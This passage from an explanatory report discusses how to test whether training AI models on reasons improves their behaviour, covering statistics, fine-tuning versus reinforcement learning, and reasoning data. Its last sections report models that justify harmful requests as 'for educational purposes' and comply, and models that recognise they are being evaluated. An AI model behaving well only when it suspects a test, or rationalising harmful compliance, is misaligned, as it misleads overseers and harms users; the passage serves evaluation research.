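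The same model should write both the version with reasons and the control without them, because a familiar style can help on its own. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that models could improve more from model-written solutions with wrong answers than from correct human-written ones. The paper's explanation is that the model-written text was closer to what the models would have produced themselves. Paraphrasing the human solutions to be more like the model's own writing also raised scores.

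When the text is reasoning that leads to an answer, researchers can also vary whether the reasoning and the answer are correct. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) uses examples in which only the reasoning, only the answer, or both are wrong. It corrupts between 10% and 100% of the training data, which lets researchers see how much damage each kind of error does.

### Sampling error and repeated training

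Suppose the assistant fails in 15 of 100 test episodes after training on refusals alone, and in 3 of 100 after training on refusals with reasons. (The rates are those of Anthropic's honeypot experiment, but the sample size is invented.) The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of episodes. The square root is 0.040, so the margin is about 8 points and the interval runs from about 4 to 20. A reduction of 4 points and one of 20 would both be compatible with these results.

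The formula assumes that the episodes are independent. If the 100 episodes are repeated runs of three scenarios, they measure behaviour in those scenarios fairly well but provide much less evidence about a fourth.

The interval also applies only to these two trained models. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so a second run could produce a model that fails more or less often. With one run per condition, it is unclear how much of the 12 points comes from the reasons and how much from randomness in training.

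Suppose failure rates vary between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one run of each recipe, the interval for the difference between them then widens to between −4 and 28 points, so the reasons might have had no effect. Testing each model on 10,000 episodes would narrow the interval only to between −2 and 26. Five runs of each recipe, with 100 episodes per run, would narrow it to between about 5 and 19. That interval is for the average difference between the recipes, so if the developer trained one more model with each recipe and tested both on 100 episodes, the difference between those two could still fall about 16 points above or below the true average.

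*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) used three runs for most conditions and gave every model the same test questions so that differences in the questions would not add noise. It treated any rerun as a new random sample because training on its hardware gave different results even with the same random seed.

### Fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Many methods for teaching with language fine-tune a model on text, and researchers disagree about how well fine-tuning generalises. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game in which it had to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings were all worth 10 in training, but 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For a navigation task, they trained the model with compass directions and tested it with "left" and "right".

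| Test with changed rules, text only | Before | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game solved | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation steps correct | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

The pattern was the same in versions with images. The reinforcement learner could also revise its answers after reading messages from an automatic checker, and it generalised better when allowed more attempts. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the checking.

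Both tests change an instruction that was fixed throughout training, which is the weakness Lin and colleagues found in Sokoban. Their Qwen model fine-tuned with varied names and written reasoning beat the one trained by reinforcement learning in every column of the table. But their reinforcement learning baseline was sometimes poor, and with a Llama model it solved only 43% of even the familiar kind of puzzle.

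The length of training also matters. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 20,480 maths problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the models' maths had improved but some other abilities had got worse, as earlier studies had found. After eight passes, the larger models beat their starting scores on most tests of programming, science and general ability.

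*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning usually gets more examples than fine-tuning. In the paper's maths experiments, reinforcement learning used eight attempts per question, while ordinary fine-tuning used one correct solution. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on 12 tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning nearly matched this when it had as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning, about 39,000. It fully matched it when about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers were added, perhaps because many of these contained useful steps.

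Some of these scores probably reflect the format of the answers. One fine-tuned model got 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 10%, so it can't have given usable answers to most questions.

Both replies also used training text from models that had already been through reinforcement learning on the task. All of Lin and colleagues' written reasoning came from such a model, as did 90% of the solutions in Hou and colleagues' best mixture. Their results show that a model can learn general behaviour by imitation, but reinforcement learning may still be needed to produce behaviour worth imitating. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that process images, also looks for an explanation in the data and proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to narrow the gap.

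The dispute is a reason to check for weak baselines when a paper claims that training on reasons or critiques improves generalisation. A model fine-tuned without them may look rigid only because its prompts never varied or its training was too short.

### Reasoning and critiques on unfamiliar tasks

Ren and colleagues also ran the control without reasons, removing the exploratory reasoning from the training data but keeping the questions and the step-by-step final solutions. The table shows percentage scores for Qwen3-14B.

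| Test | Before | Solutions only | Reasoning and solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 77.8 | 82.4 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 40.3 | 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 44.1 | 48.3 | 63.3 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 64.2 | 71.7 | 68.9 |

The reasoning helped with programming and science, although the training problems covered neither. Part of what transferred seems to be a habit of trying, checking and backtracking. Reasoning about a simple arithmetic game, with no other mathematics, raised the science score to 53.0. But the benefit depended on the model. In the 8-billion-parameter version, reasoning added nothing to programming, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test. The versions with reasoning were also much longer, and the comparison did not control for length.

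Results conflict on whether the content of reasoning matters when models are trained on shuffled or corrupted versions of it. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), models trained from scratch on reasoning unrelated to the problem did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning, and generalised better out of distribution. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that a model trained on school-style maths problems with reasoning from other problems still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, but models trained on correct reasoning did far better on problems that needed more steps than any in training. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. In both studies, models trained on unrelated reasoning still did fairly well on familiar problems, so the shuffled-text control is most informative when testers also run it out of distribution.

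Training a model on explanations written with the answer in view can make it perform worse. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), such training more than halved Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a maths competition. The paper attributes the drop to the explanations' confident style, which never explores alternatives, and to a lack of hard mathematics in the training data. A method that reduced the influence of the known answer recovered about 30% of the loss. ExPO also shows the model the answer, so its success may not extend to other data.

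Other results are mixed:

- *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) tested models on language tasks absent from training. Training on labels alone already helped, and adding rationales helped substantially more, especially in small models.
- *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found that rationales improved some tasks and harmed others. Training on many tasks together did not change which ones benefited.
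- *CritiCal* (2025) trained models on critiques of their confidence in general-knowledge questions and tested them on altered maths problems. Their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right, while two ordinary fine-tuning methods made it a worse one. This is a gain in knowing when an answer is reliable, which is different from giving better answers.

### Fine words and bad actions

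A model can state a principle and then break it, like the one that quoted the shipping charter before choosing the cheapest crew. Ren and colleagues found similar behaviour when they gave their maths-trained models harmful requests. The models often began with a warning, then justified the request with phrases such as "for educational purposes" and complied. Such self-justification appeared in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training on solutions alone, and 67.3% after training with reasoning. A test that checked only for signs of ethical concern could have scored this change as an improvement.

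Where possible, testers should score what the model did. For the email assistant, a program can check whether the file left the company. When the output is advice, a judge has to read it and can mistake eloquence for good advice. Testers can guard against this by removing the reasons and having the judge score only the recommendation. Checking the reasoning carefully may not be enough. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning rose from 0.5% to 31.6% as problems grew from 15 to 23 operations. At 23 operations, half of the invalid reasoning passed every check of its form and arithmetic.

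### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it has realised that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. They showed each model 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each came from. The score is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5.

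Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In all three commercial families, the newest model scored highest, so later models may be even better.

Differences between models confound the measurement. Every judge rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and among real transcripts, the source model explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. Questions chosen to work well on one model lowered another's score by up to 0.08, so the researchers chose questions separately for each model.

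These scores measure how well models recognise a test when asked. They don't measure how often models notice a test unprompted or change their behaviour because of it. Li and colleagues cite other evidence on both points. In tests for scheming, Apollo Research, a safety organisation, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Several teams have also changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test.

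If the assistant trained with reasons and the one trained without them recognise the test equally often, both may look safer than they are, though the comparison could still be fair. But training on ethical reasons might make a model better at spotting ethical tests. To check, the developer can measure how often each model recognises the test and see whether the difference in failures remains in scenarios that neither identifies as a test.
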